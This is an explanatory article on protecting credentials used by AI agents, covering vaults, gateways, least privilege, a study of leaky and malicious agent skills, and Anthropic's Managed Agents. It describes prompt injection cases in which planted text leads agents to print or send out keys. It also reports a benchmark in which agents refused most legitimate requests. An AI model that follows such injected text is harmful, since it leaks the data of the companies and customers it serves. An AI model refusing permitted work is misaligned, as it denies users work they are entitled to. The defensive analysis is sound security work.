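# Keeping credentials away from AI-directed code that reaches company data

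## How AI tools reach company data and where credentials sit

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code, sort mail and pay invoices, and this work requires access to the systems that hold company data. To use one of these systems, a caller must present a credential, or secret, that proves it has permission. For a database this is a password, and for a mail or payment service it is some kind of key.

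An AI agent is a poor place to keep a credential. The model writes or directs much of the code that runs during a task, and its output depends on all the text it has read so far, some of which may come from strangers. A number of companies therefore keep the credential in a separate service, which makes the call and returns only the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can't take the key from it, but can still make calls with the key through the agent and do quite a lot of damage that way.

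### The agent loop and its tools

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as running a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

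The model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text. The prompt also keeps growing. Codex resends the full history on every pass, so a string that appears once in a tool's output is sent to the model's provider again with each later call, until the conversation ends or the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information by searching or reading files, and execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

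Many developers connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and it can run on the same machine as the agent or across the internet. According to the project's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the AI application requests a list of tools from each server and gets back each tool's name, description and expected inputs. It shows the combined list to the model. When the model outputs a call, the application routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation. In its July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits.

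Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the application enforces this. Results still go to the model, including any secrets a server puts in them.

### Keys, tokens and the places that hold them

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and that the customer's program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it, usually until someone revokes it.

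An access token is a credential for limited use, unrelated to the text tokens that a model reads. Most services issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard in which the user approves a request at an authorization server and that server gives the client program a token. The token has a scope, meaning the set of actions and data it permits, and often an audience, the one service it is meant for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes a client that tries to write a file with a token that doesn't permit it. The server should refuse and name the missing scope so that the client can request it. The protocol also has rules on which service may accept which token. Despite these limits, an access token, like an API key, usually works for anyone who holds it.

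One request may need several credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists the parties to an MCP setup, including users, clients, servers, authorization servers, and the databases and internal services behind them. The agent uses one credential to access the MCP server, and the server uses another to access the database. A company can protect one of these well and the other badly.

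User-logic code, which the model or the user writes or directs, carries out the task, while platform code guards the credentials. User-logic code often runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the code can change and which network addresses it can reach. A sandbox does not protect a key that someone has put inside it with the code. It also may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

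A vault stores credentials separately and releases them only to trusted components. A gateway is a trusted service that checks and logs an agent's tool calls as they pass through it, and supplies the credentials. A credential proxy, which may be part of the gateway, attaches the real credential to a request after the request has left the sandbox. The July 2026 version of MCP makes gateways easier to build because each request over HTTP now carries the name of the tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can permit order lookups in general but cannot check whose order the agent is looking up.

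### One request through the simplest design

Suppose a small shop puts a support agent on its website. Customers ask many kinds of questions, so the developer gives the agent a tool that runs short Python scripts. The developer stores the database key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is ordinary practice and better than writing the key into the source code. The MCP specification has directed local servers to take their credentials from the environment since at least its March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

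A customer writes to ask where order 4417 is.

1. The harness puts the message into the prompt, next to the shop's instructions and the description of the Python tool.
2. The model returns a tool call with a script in it. The script reads the environment variable, connects to the database and selects the row for order 4417.
3. The harness runs the script, and the database accepts the key and returns the row.
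4. The script prints the row, and the harness appends the printout to the prompt.
5. The model writes a reply: the parcel left on Tuesday.

Any script the model writes could print the key, because every script runs with access to it. The key stays out of the model's text only if the scripts refer to it by variable name and never print its value.

A leaked key most likely goes first into the model's context, the text the model works from. If a connection fails, for example, the model may write a script that prints all the environment variables, which is a normal debugging step, and the output puts the key in the context. A developer can also put the key there directly by pasting it into the standing instructions so that the agent can log in.

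Error messages can also expose credentials, even when no one prints them on purpose. Many database libraries take the address, user name and password as one long connection string, and a badly handled failure can print the whole string. According to Vaughan (2026) in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, Codex feeds the normal output, the error output and the exit code back to the model after a command.

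Credentials can also leak through logs. Developers log tool calls and their results because agents are hard to debug otherwise, and those logs may go to a monitoring company or to colleagues who never had access to the database. Kim and colleagues identify tool outputs and logging as ways for personal data to leak from agents, and passwords can leak in the same ways.

Generated code can also leak credentials. Once a key is in the model's context, the model may write it into its next script, and if someone saves that script to a shared code repository, the key is saved there too. Researchers have measured how often published add-ons for agents leak credentials.

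Saved memory is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. A note containing login details would let the agent reuse them later, but it could also put them in the context of a conversation with a different customer. The security company Aikido cites caching SSH keys (credentials for logging in to servers) in agent memory as an example of this kind of abuse.

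If the shop notices, it can replace the key, and every copy stops working at once. The hard part is noticing.

### Prompt injection, and why instructions don't enforce anything

Everything described so far can happen by accident, but prompt injection is deliberate. Someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose the shop's order form has a box for delivery notes, and someone types in an instruction to print the environment variables and include them in the reply. The instruction has no effect until the agent looks up that order. The harness then appends the note to the prompt with the rest of the row, and the model may follow it.

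Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker controls part of the agent's user input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or document and never interacts with the agent. The shop is exposed to both, and any visitor can attempt direct injection by typing into the chat. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which the model reads before calling any tool.

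OWASP (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes ranked lists of software risks, cites a case called EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently send data out. It is less clear how common such attacks are. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that prompt injection still tops OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, though incidents have been limited. OWASP found that practitioners' concern about the disclosure of sensitive information closely matches the record of incidents. Such disclosure typically starts when a user accidentally enters credentials or personal data, which the system later shows to somebody else. Accidental disclosure is therefore probably a bigger concern for a company than clever attackers.

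Telling the agent in its instructions never to reveal the database key may well help some of the time, but it doesn't enforce anything, because the shop's line and the attacker's note both reach the model as text in one prompt. Codex labels each message with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system messages above the user's. But Bolin describes the role as an indication of how much weight the content should have, which is a matter of degree. By contrast, if a database account doesn't have the right to read the payments table, the database returns an error however the request is worded.

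Filtering the agent's replies has a similar weakness. A script can reverse or encode the key before printing it, and a filter that looks for the exact string will let it through.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns developers not to treat the system prompt (the standing instructions) as a secret or a security control, and to leave credentials and connection strings out of it. The 2026 edition extends the warning to everything a developer gives the model that the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions. As SC Media reports, developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, and should not rely on it alone to decide who may do what.

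### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The remedies that do enforce something are not new. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for systems that many people share, and two of them appear in nearly every design for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The shop's key probably opens the entire database, because the developer made one account and used it for everything. The support agent only needs to read orders. An account that can only read the orders table would greatly reduce the possible damage, even if its key leaked.

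Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. For a gateway, this means that there must be no way to reach the data without going through it. If a script in the sandbox can open its own connection to the database, the gateway can't check the traffic on that connection. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

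"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines a "protected subsystem" as a set of procedures and data in which only those procedures can touch the data, and outside programs can call them only at fixed entry points. A vault with a gateway in front of it roughly fits that definition. The paper also defines "confinement" as allowing a borrowed program to use data while making sure that it can't release the data. Confinement is much harder to achieve. A gateway that gives the agent a customer's address is working correctly, but where the address goes next depends on what other tools the agent has.

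*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and because it did, the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

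The user had no right to access that file and never obtained a credential for it. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and itself, and could not specify which it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

One possible fix was to make the compiler refuse to write to its own directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and permit access to it. The user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to hand over. In *On access control, capabilities,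 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

An agent closely fits Hardy's description of a confused deputy. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that makes security software, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". In the shop, a customer can cause the problem with one sentence, by asking about order 4418, which belongs to somebody else. The agent looks it up with a key that can read every order, and the reply contains a stranger's address. Moving the key to a vault doesn't help, because the customer can get the address without having the key. It does help if the gateway takes the customer's number from the website login and returns only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model puts in the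 call. This resembles Hardy's ticket, because the right to see the order comes from the person who is asking.

### Who can read the credential, who can cause its use, and what it permits

Whether an agent's credentials are "safe" is three separate questions: who can read them, who can cause the system to use them, and what they permit. A company can change the answer to one without changing the others.

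| The shop's design | Who can read the key | Who can cause its use | What the key permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the whole database in an environment variable | Any script the model writes, and anyone who sees a leaked copy | Anyone whose text reaches the model, and anyone with a copy | Reading and changing everything |
| The same, with an account that can only read orders | No change | No change | Reading every customer's orders |
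| That key in a vault, with a gateway that makes the call | The vault, the gateway and the people who run them | Anyone whose text reaches the model, through calls the gateway accepts | Reading every customer's orders |
| The same, with the customer's number taken from the login | No change from the vault design | Anyone whose text reaches the model, but only for the logged-in customer's orders | Reading every customer's orders, if someone breaks into the gateway |

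Hiding the key from the agent is worthwhile even though attackers can still trick the agent. If the database accepts outside connections, someone who copies the key can use it from another computer for anything the account allows, without going through the shop's gateway or appearing in its logs. An attacker who can only steer the agent has to go through the gateway, which logs each call, and loses access when the shop switches the agent off. The benefit depends on what is behind the gateway. It is very small for a tool that looks up opening hours, and if a tool reads card numbers, even one accepted call may expose too much data.

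## A study of credential leaks in agent skills

The developer of the shop's support agent wrote its Python tool from scratch, but developers can also install skills, which are ready-made packages that tell an agent how to do a particular job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports credential leaks in 3.1% of a sample of 17,022 published skills. Most of the leaks were accidents, and the usual cause was a print statement that someone had forgotten to remove.

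A skill consists of a text file that describes in ordinary language what the agent should do, and scripts in Python, JavaScript or another programming language that carry out those instructions. The harness puts the text into the model's context, and the model selects which scripts to run.

Many agent frameworks run these scripts directly on the user's computer, with the same rights as the agent. A script can therefore read the agent's environment variables, open the files where developers keep cloud keys, and connect to the internet. If the agent's process has access to the payroll database password, so does a weather skill, even though nobody decided it should. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Hardy's tickets work the opposite way, because a program receives them one at a time, each for a specific purpose. Most skills also come from code repositories and community sites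 that don't systematically check how skills handle credentials.

### From 17,022 skills to 520

Chen and colleagues took their skills from SkillsMP, a large open marketplace that held 170,226 current and past skills on February 12, 2026. They sampled a random tenth because they planned to run the suspicious skills and couldn't run all of those in the full collection. They counted any exposure of a credential as a leak if the skill neither declared the exposure nor needed it for its stated job. For example, printing a weather service's key counts as a leak, but sending it to that service doesn't.

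The first filter was a keyword search for signs of nine types of credential, such as the opening characters of well-known API keys or code that reads environment variables. It removed 8,343 skills that had no matches. A match in a skill's text counted only if nearby sentences also mentioned an action such as sending or logging, or resembled a prompt injection or a scam. A match in a script counted only if the code passed the credential to a function that prints data, writes it to a file or sends it over the network. This left 3,156 skills.

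The researchers then ran each of these in its own sandbox with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied mock credentials, each with a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to one skill and one run. Each skill ran three times on its advertised job and three times with planted text that tried to make the agent reveal the credentials. The researchers kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three ordinary runs or in any of the three runs with planted text.

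Finally, three of the researchers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They found that 907 skills had a declared and necessary reason to send the credential. The other 520 had 1,708 issues, which the researchers attributed to carelessness in 437 skills and malice in the other 83.

The count of 520 leaking skills is probably too low for SkillsMP. The keyword search removed almost half of the sample before anyone ran it, and a short shell script that prints the whole environment may not contain any of the keywords. The detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could miss a leak if the script first copied the key into another variable. Each sandbox run lasted at most two minutes, so a skill that waits longer before doing anything harmful could pass. On the other hand, a single success with planted text was enough to keep a skill in the count, which could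 make the count too high. If the sample is representative, SkillsMP held about 5,200 leaking skills in total, but other marketplaces may have quite different rates.

### How a print statement leaks a key

The careless skills had 1,371 issues, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) were what Chen and colleagues call information exposure, mostly through printing and logging. Programmers often print values while working on a script, for example to check that it has logged in correctly. The output appears on the screen when a person runs the script, but when an agent runs it, the output goes into the model's context, including any key that was printed.

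One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. Anyone who could talk to the agent could then ask it for the tokens. In the sandbox, planted text also caused the tokens to leak.

Once a key is in the model's context, an attacker still has to ask for it, plant an instruction or read the logs to get it. The study doesn't measure how often that happens. Chen and colleagues suggest that frameworks remove recognizable credentials from a script's output before the model receives it. Such a filter should catch many accidental leaks, because a forgotten print statement doesn't encode the key. It might miss a key that an attacker has encoded.

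Scanning only the scripts before publication would miss leaks in most of the 520 skills. In 397 of them, a reviewer had to read the text and the code together to see the leak. For example, an agent following the text might pass the user's key to a function that forwards it to an address not given in the text. Only 107 skills had a leak that was visible from the code alone.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leak credentials "during normal execution", without special privileges. The other 54 have secrets written into their published files but don't leak any when they run. "Normal" seems too strong, because the study's own breakdown shows that 237 of the 520 leaked when the sandbox gave the agent planted text, but did so at most once in three ordinary runs. Only 283 leaked repeatedly without an attacker. For an agent that reads mail from strangers, the relevant figure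 is 466, but for one that reads only its owner's files, it is closer to 283.

### Malicious skills, and secrets that survive in copies

The 83 malicious skills made up about 0.5% of the sample. One offered weather forecasts and sent the user's credential file to an outsider. Another posed as a trading tool, downloaded hidden code and showed a fake Mac password window. About three in eight combined several techniques, typically disguising the harmful code from scanners and then giving the attacker remote control of the machine. An earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%, so the true share is uncertain. SkillsMP removed all 83 after the researchers reported them.

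Skills that leaked credentials through carelessness were harder to clean up. In 107 of them, the developer had left a credential in the published files. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them, but other people had already copied the repositories, and deleting a credential from the original doesn't delete it from the copies. The researchers found the same credentials in more than 50 copies.

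Only revoking the credential makes the copies useless, and many owners never do it. In January 2026, GitGuardian (2026), a company that scans code for secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked.

About 72% of the cases with a secret in the files showed signs of AI-assisted programming, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the notes on a code change. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit of putting secrets in files. They may be right, but they give no comparable figure for skills without such secrets, so the 72% may only reflect how many skill authors use an assistant.

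### Which leaks end when the code has no credential

The study describes ten leakage patterns in enough detail to work out what would change under a design that keeps the credential away from the code, such as Anthropic's Managed Agents or Corvic's vault. It didn't test any such design.

| Pattern | Issues | Typical case | If the code never held the user's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | 1,007 | A script prints a key | Mostly ends |
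| Hardcoded credentials | 249 | An author publishes a skill with a key in it | Remains, because the key is the author's |
| Insecure storage | 110 | A script passes a key on the command line, where other programs can see it | Ends |
| Artifact leakage | 5 | A key stays behind in a temporary file or command history | Mostly ends |
| Remote exploitation | 176 | A backdoor lets an outsider run commands | Remains |
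| Defense evasion | 116 | Encoding hides harmful code from scanners | Remains |
| Credential compromise | 28 | A script steals keys, or tricks the user into typing a password | Theft from the sandbox ends, and the trick remains |
| Data exfiltration | 12 | A script records keystrokes or sends data to an outsider | Remains for all other data |
| Resource hijacking | 4 | A script uses the computer to mine cryptocurrency | Remains |
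| Persistence | 1 | A script keeps a way back in for the attacker | Remains |

Information exposure, insecure storage and artifact leakage together account for about two thirds of the 1,708 issues. All three are accidents, and keeping a key out of a script prevents the script from accidentally printing it.

A proxy that only adds a stored key to outgoing requests wouldn't prevent every leak. If a script logs in itself, the service sends back fresh tokens, which the script can print, so the trusted side has to handle logins and renewals as well. Another skill in the study, which packages Mac applications, wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other programs could read. Signing happens on the local machine, so there is no outgoing request for a proxy to add the key to. To keep that key out of the code, a company would need a separate signing service.

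The design does much less against malicious skills, because a backdoor can still send requests through the proxy and read the responses. Limiting the network addresses the sandbox can reach probably helps more, since many of these skills download code from the attacker or send data out.

The model can also leak a credential without any faulty script. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents with deceptive pages and messages designed to extract credentials, and every model leaked some. When the task directed the agent to log in, the leak rate ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%. Agents that acted more independently leaked less, but they also refused many legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate, for example, fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its rate of mistaken refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. An agent that doesn't know the password can't type it into a fake login page, so withholding the password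 avoids this trade-off, as long as the proxy checks the destination before it attaches the real credential.

### Secrets in configuration and settings files

Agent credentials also leak in places other than skills. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code changes on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. The number of code changes grew by 43%, so secrets per change fell slightly. Changes that developers made with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public changes. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since a person still decides what to accept and publish.

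Configuration files for MCP contained 24,008 different secrets, and 2,117 of them were valid. This is partly because popular setup guides often recommend putting the API key directly into the configuration file, so a developer who then publishes the project publishes the key too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists keys for web search services among the most common valid secrets in these files, and a thief could use one to run up a bill. But 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which matter far more because they can give a thief access to whatever the company stores there.

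In November 2026 the security company Apiiro described a leak caused by a convenience feature in Claude Code. Before running a command, Claude Code asks the developer for permission and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again". If the developer picks it, Claude Code saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder. A command that logs in to a database may include the password, which is then saved too. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro reproduced the behavior with current models and concluded that it comes from the way Claude Code saves permissions, so a better model wouldn't fix it. The secrets also build up over time. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest files.

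Apiiro found 104,185 of these settings files on public GitHub, and 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained a real secret. Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that the total is 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when older file versions, shared settings and saved agent transcripts are included. More than a third of the secrets give direct access to a database. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one organization confirmed its key was live.

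An earlier scan covered npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the settings file, and that 33 of those files contained live credentials. That rate, about 7.7%, is far above Apiiro's 1.1%, but the two scans looked at different collections of files.

Chen and colleagues found only five cases of credentials left behind in files of this general kind, the rarest accident in their study. But they examined finished skills, and these settings files accumulate in developers' working folders, so the accident may be fairly common elsewhere.

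### Build systems that read text from outsiders

Software projects commonly use a build system, a service that automatically tests and packages the code when someone proposes a change. The build system needs credentials for tasks such as publishing a new version. Some projects now run a coding agent there to review changes or sort incoming bug reports. On a public project anyone can submit a change or a bug report, so text from strangers reaches an agent that runs in the same system as the project's credentials.

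In April 2026 researchers showed that this combination was unsafe in products from three vendors. SecurityWeek reports that specially written text in public project discussions could hijack agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reprints a post in which Aonan Guan, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents could leak the project's own API keys and access tokens. In August the security company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) notes in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, under default settings, so careless customers are unlikely to be the cause.

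Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI in April, with the highest possible severity score, and credited researchers at Novee and at Pillar Security. The advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), acknowledges that content from outsiders could lead to an attacker's code running in automated jobs. Google changed the program so that it no longer automatically trusts a project's folder in such jobs and enforces the project's list of permitted commands even in a mode that previously ignored it. These changes restrict what the agent will run but leave the keys in the build job, so another flaw of the same kind could expose them again.

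## Anthropic's Managed Agents: a vault and proxy outside the sandbox

Managed Agents is an Anthropic service that runs agents for other companies, and it has been in public beta since April 2026. The customer chooses the model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic supplies the harness and, by default, the sandbox. In Anthropic's first design, the agent's code ran next to the credentials, the same weakness as in the build systems discussed earlier. Anthropic now keeps the credentials for outside tools in a vault, and a proxy attaches them to the agent's calls. Code in the sandbox can't read these credentials from the vault, but an attacker who takes over the agent can still use them through the proxy.

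### The first design and why Anthropic dropped it

At first, each agent ran in a single container, an isolated environment that a server can start and discard. The container held the harness, the session record, the code the model wrote and credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could get the credentials by planting text that made the model read the container's environment variables. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new sessions without the original restrictions and give those sessions work.

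Anthropic also had operational reasons to change the design, which its engineers describe first. When a container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness looked the same from outside as a network fault or a failed container. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data. Customers who wanted the agent to work in their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

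Anthropic split the container into a session log, a harness and a sandbox. The log records every event in order. The harness calls the model, routes its tool calls and writes events to the log. The sandbox runs code and edits files. The harness calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox's container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can try again in a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

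This split protects credentials only if someone also moves them out of the sandbox. Anthropic used one method for MCP tools and another for code repositories.

### One tool call through the proxy

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* uses the example of Alice, whose agent writes a digest of her Slack messages. The developer creates a vault for Alice and stores her Slack token in it under the address of Slack's MCP server. The agent's configuration contains the same address but no token, so the developer can use one agent for many people. The developer then starts a session and names Alice's vault.

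1. The model outputs a call to a Slack tool.
2. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, which also receives a session token. This token identifies the session and is separate from Alice's Slack token.
3. The proxy searches the session's vaults for a credential stored under the address of Slack's server, and uses the first match. If there is no match, it tries the call without a credential, which fails if the server requires one.
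4. The proxy fetches Alice's Slack token, adds it to the request and calls Slack's server.
5. Slack's server returns the messages. The harness writes them to the session log and gives them to the model.

Anthropic also renews Alice's Slack token when it expires, if the developer has stored a refresh token. The agent's code therefore never has to log in to Slack and never receives a new token that it could print.

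| Component | What it can read | What it can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation, including tool results | Credentials in the vault |
| Harness | The session log, tool calls and results | Credentials in the vault |
| Code in the sandbox | Files in the sandbox and whatever the agent passes to it | Credentials in the vault |
| Proxy | The session token, Alice's Slack token, and the call and its result | The rest of the conversation, as far as Anthropic describes the design |
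| Slack's MCP server | Alice's Slack token and the arguments of the call | Her tokens for other services |
| Developer | The session's events, and the name and address of each credential | The secret itself, once stored |

Keeping credentials away from the harness is useful because the harness logs so much, and it can't accidentally log Alice's Slack token if it never receives it. But secrets can still enter the log from elsewhere. If a colleague has sent Alice a password on Slack and a tool call retrieves that message, the password reaches both the model and the log. *Managed Agents*, a reference file that Anthropic supplies to coding agents, also warns against pasting API keys into the instructions, because the keys stay in the session's history.

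According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the vault requires a signed request token for every retrieval and uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the credential and another encrypts that key. These measures guard against theft of the vault's contents, but not against a hijacked agent. The customer also has to trust Anthropic with the credentials, and a serious break-in there could affect many companies at once.

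Anthropic later added placeholders for programs that expect an API key in an environment variable. It replaces the placeholder with the real key after a request leaves the sandbox, much as Corvic's vault does.

### Whether code in the sandbox can read a repository token

Coding agents need to download a project's repository and send changes back, usually with a program called Git. Anthropic's April post describes using the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox at set-up, then wiring the token into the "local git remote", the saved address that Git uses for later downloads and uploads. The agent can then run the usual Git commands without handling the token.

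It is unclear from this wording whether other code in the sandbox can read the token. One common way to wire a token into a remote is to write it into the remote's address, which Git saves as plain text in a configuration file in the project folder, where any script could read it. Another way is to point the remote at a proxy that holds the token.

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a security review by hi120ki, describes the token as embedded in the remote but also concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials. If the token is in the remote's saved address, that conclusion is wrong.

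In the customer documentation, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* states only that API responses won't repeat the token, not whether sandbox code can read it. Anthropic answers that question in its reference files for coding agents, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, come with Claude Code. The file on environments and resources, also titled *Managed Agents*, states that the token never enters the container. A Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's June post likewise says that repository tokens are kept in a separate vault.

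Code in the sandbox therefore probably can't read the token, and the April wording is either imprecise or out of date. A customer could check by starting a session with a disposable token and searching the project's Git configuration for it. This would take a few minutes and seems worth doing before giving the service a token for anything important.

### Whether narrow scopes are enough

A company could instead leave the token in the sandbox and restrict what the token permits. Anthropic calls this "an obvious mitigation" but objects that it assumes limits on what Claude can do with a restricted token, and that the models keep getting more capable.

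The objection is only partly right. A service enforces a token's scope no matter how capable the model is, but a more capable model may find uses for the permitted actions that the developer never considered. Suppose a token only permits changes to one repository, and the project's build system automatically runs each change with access to a key for publishing new versions. An agent could write a change that makes the build system print that key. To prevent this, the developer would have had to anticipate it when choosing the scope.

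But the same problem exists when the token is behind a proxy. An agent that can send changes through the Git proxy can send this one too, without reading the token. So Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to rely on scopes alone, but it doesn't show that hiding the token solves the problem that scopes leave. The proxy does prevent anyone from taking the token and using it elsewhere. For MCP tools, it also restricts the agent to the actions that the server offers, which may be far fewer than the token permits.

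Narrow scopes can be awkward to set up. Anthropic advises customers to give GitHub tokens the minimum permissions, but it lists the same scope, "repo", for copying a private repository and for proposing changes. An agent that only needs to read code would then have a token that can also change it. The reference file for coding agents instead describes GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which have a read-only setting.

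The vault can't reduce a token's permissions either. As hi120ki points out, if a Slack token permits both reading and posting, the developer can't store it as read-only. The developer can block the posting tool in Managed Agents or require a person to approve each use, but someone who got the token another way could still post with it.

### Stolen session tokens and shared vaults

A thief who copied Alice's session token might be able to send requests to the proxy and have it use any credential in that session's vaults. The thief could then read her Slack messages, and post as her if her Slack token permits it, without seeing the Slack token. Whether this would work depends on details that Anthropic's post leaves out, such as how long a session token lasts and whether the proxy accepts requests from outside Anthropic's network.

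It also depends on where the session token is. In the engineering post, the harness routes tool calls, so the token may never enter the sandbox. But the reference file on tools describes the proxy adding credentials after a request "leaves the sandbox". If MCP requests start inside the sandbox, code there might be able to copy the token or send its own requests.

Losing a session token should still be less serious than losing the Slack token, which a thief could use directly at Slack. The developer can also cut off access by deleting the credential from the vault. Running sessions pick up the change without a restart, but there may be a delay because Anthropic only promises to recheck credentials periodically.

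The customer's Anthropic API key is a bigger worry because anyone who has it can start a session with any vault in the key's workspace, the shared area where a company's developers manage their agents. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that vaults belong to the whole workspace.

hi120ki gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each store a token for Notion, a service for shared documents. Bob starts a session but names Alice's vault instead of his own. He never sees her token, but his agent can read and change her documents. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since the proxy uses Alice's authority for Bob. Notion can't easily catch the mistake, because the request arrives with a valid token of Alice's.

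To prevent this, hi120ki recommends letting only administrators use Anthropic's console and giving everyone else a separate website. hi120ki has published software for such a site. It identifies each person from their login and picks the matching vault, so Bob can't choose Alice's. The shop could do the same with its customers. But the server that starts the sessions still has the API key, and anyone who steals the key can use every vault in the workspace. The shop would have to guard it at least as carefully as its old database password.

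### Why responses start sooner

Anthropic reports that the new design cut the median time to first token by roughly 60%. This is how long a session waits for the model to produce its first token, or piece of text. The 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions, fell by more than 90%.

These gains come from starting containers only when a session needs them. In the first design, every session had to start a container and copy the repository before the model could begin, even if the task never used the sandbox. Now the model can begin at once. Moving credentials to a vault doesn't obviously contribute to the speedup, and a company could get the same speedup while still putting its keys in the sandbox. The proxy probably adds a small delay to each tool call, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

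Anthropic doesn't publish the waiting times in seconds, and the percentages don't measure how much sooner a whole task finishes. An agent that needs the sandbox still has to wait for it at some point. Sessions with a repository attached may also gain less because, according to the reference file on environments, session creation waits until every file and repository is in place.

### Self-hosted sandboxes

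In May 2026 Anthropic added two features for companies that want to keep agents' code and internal systems inside their own network. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* (2026) describes this requirement as a recurring obstacle for large companies. One feature, the self-hosted sandbox, lets the customer run the agent's code on its own machines or with a hosting company of its choice.

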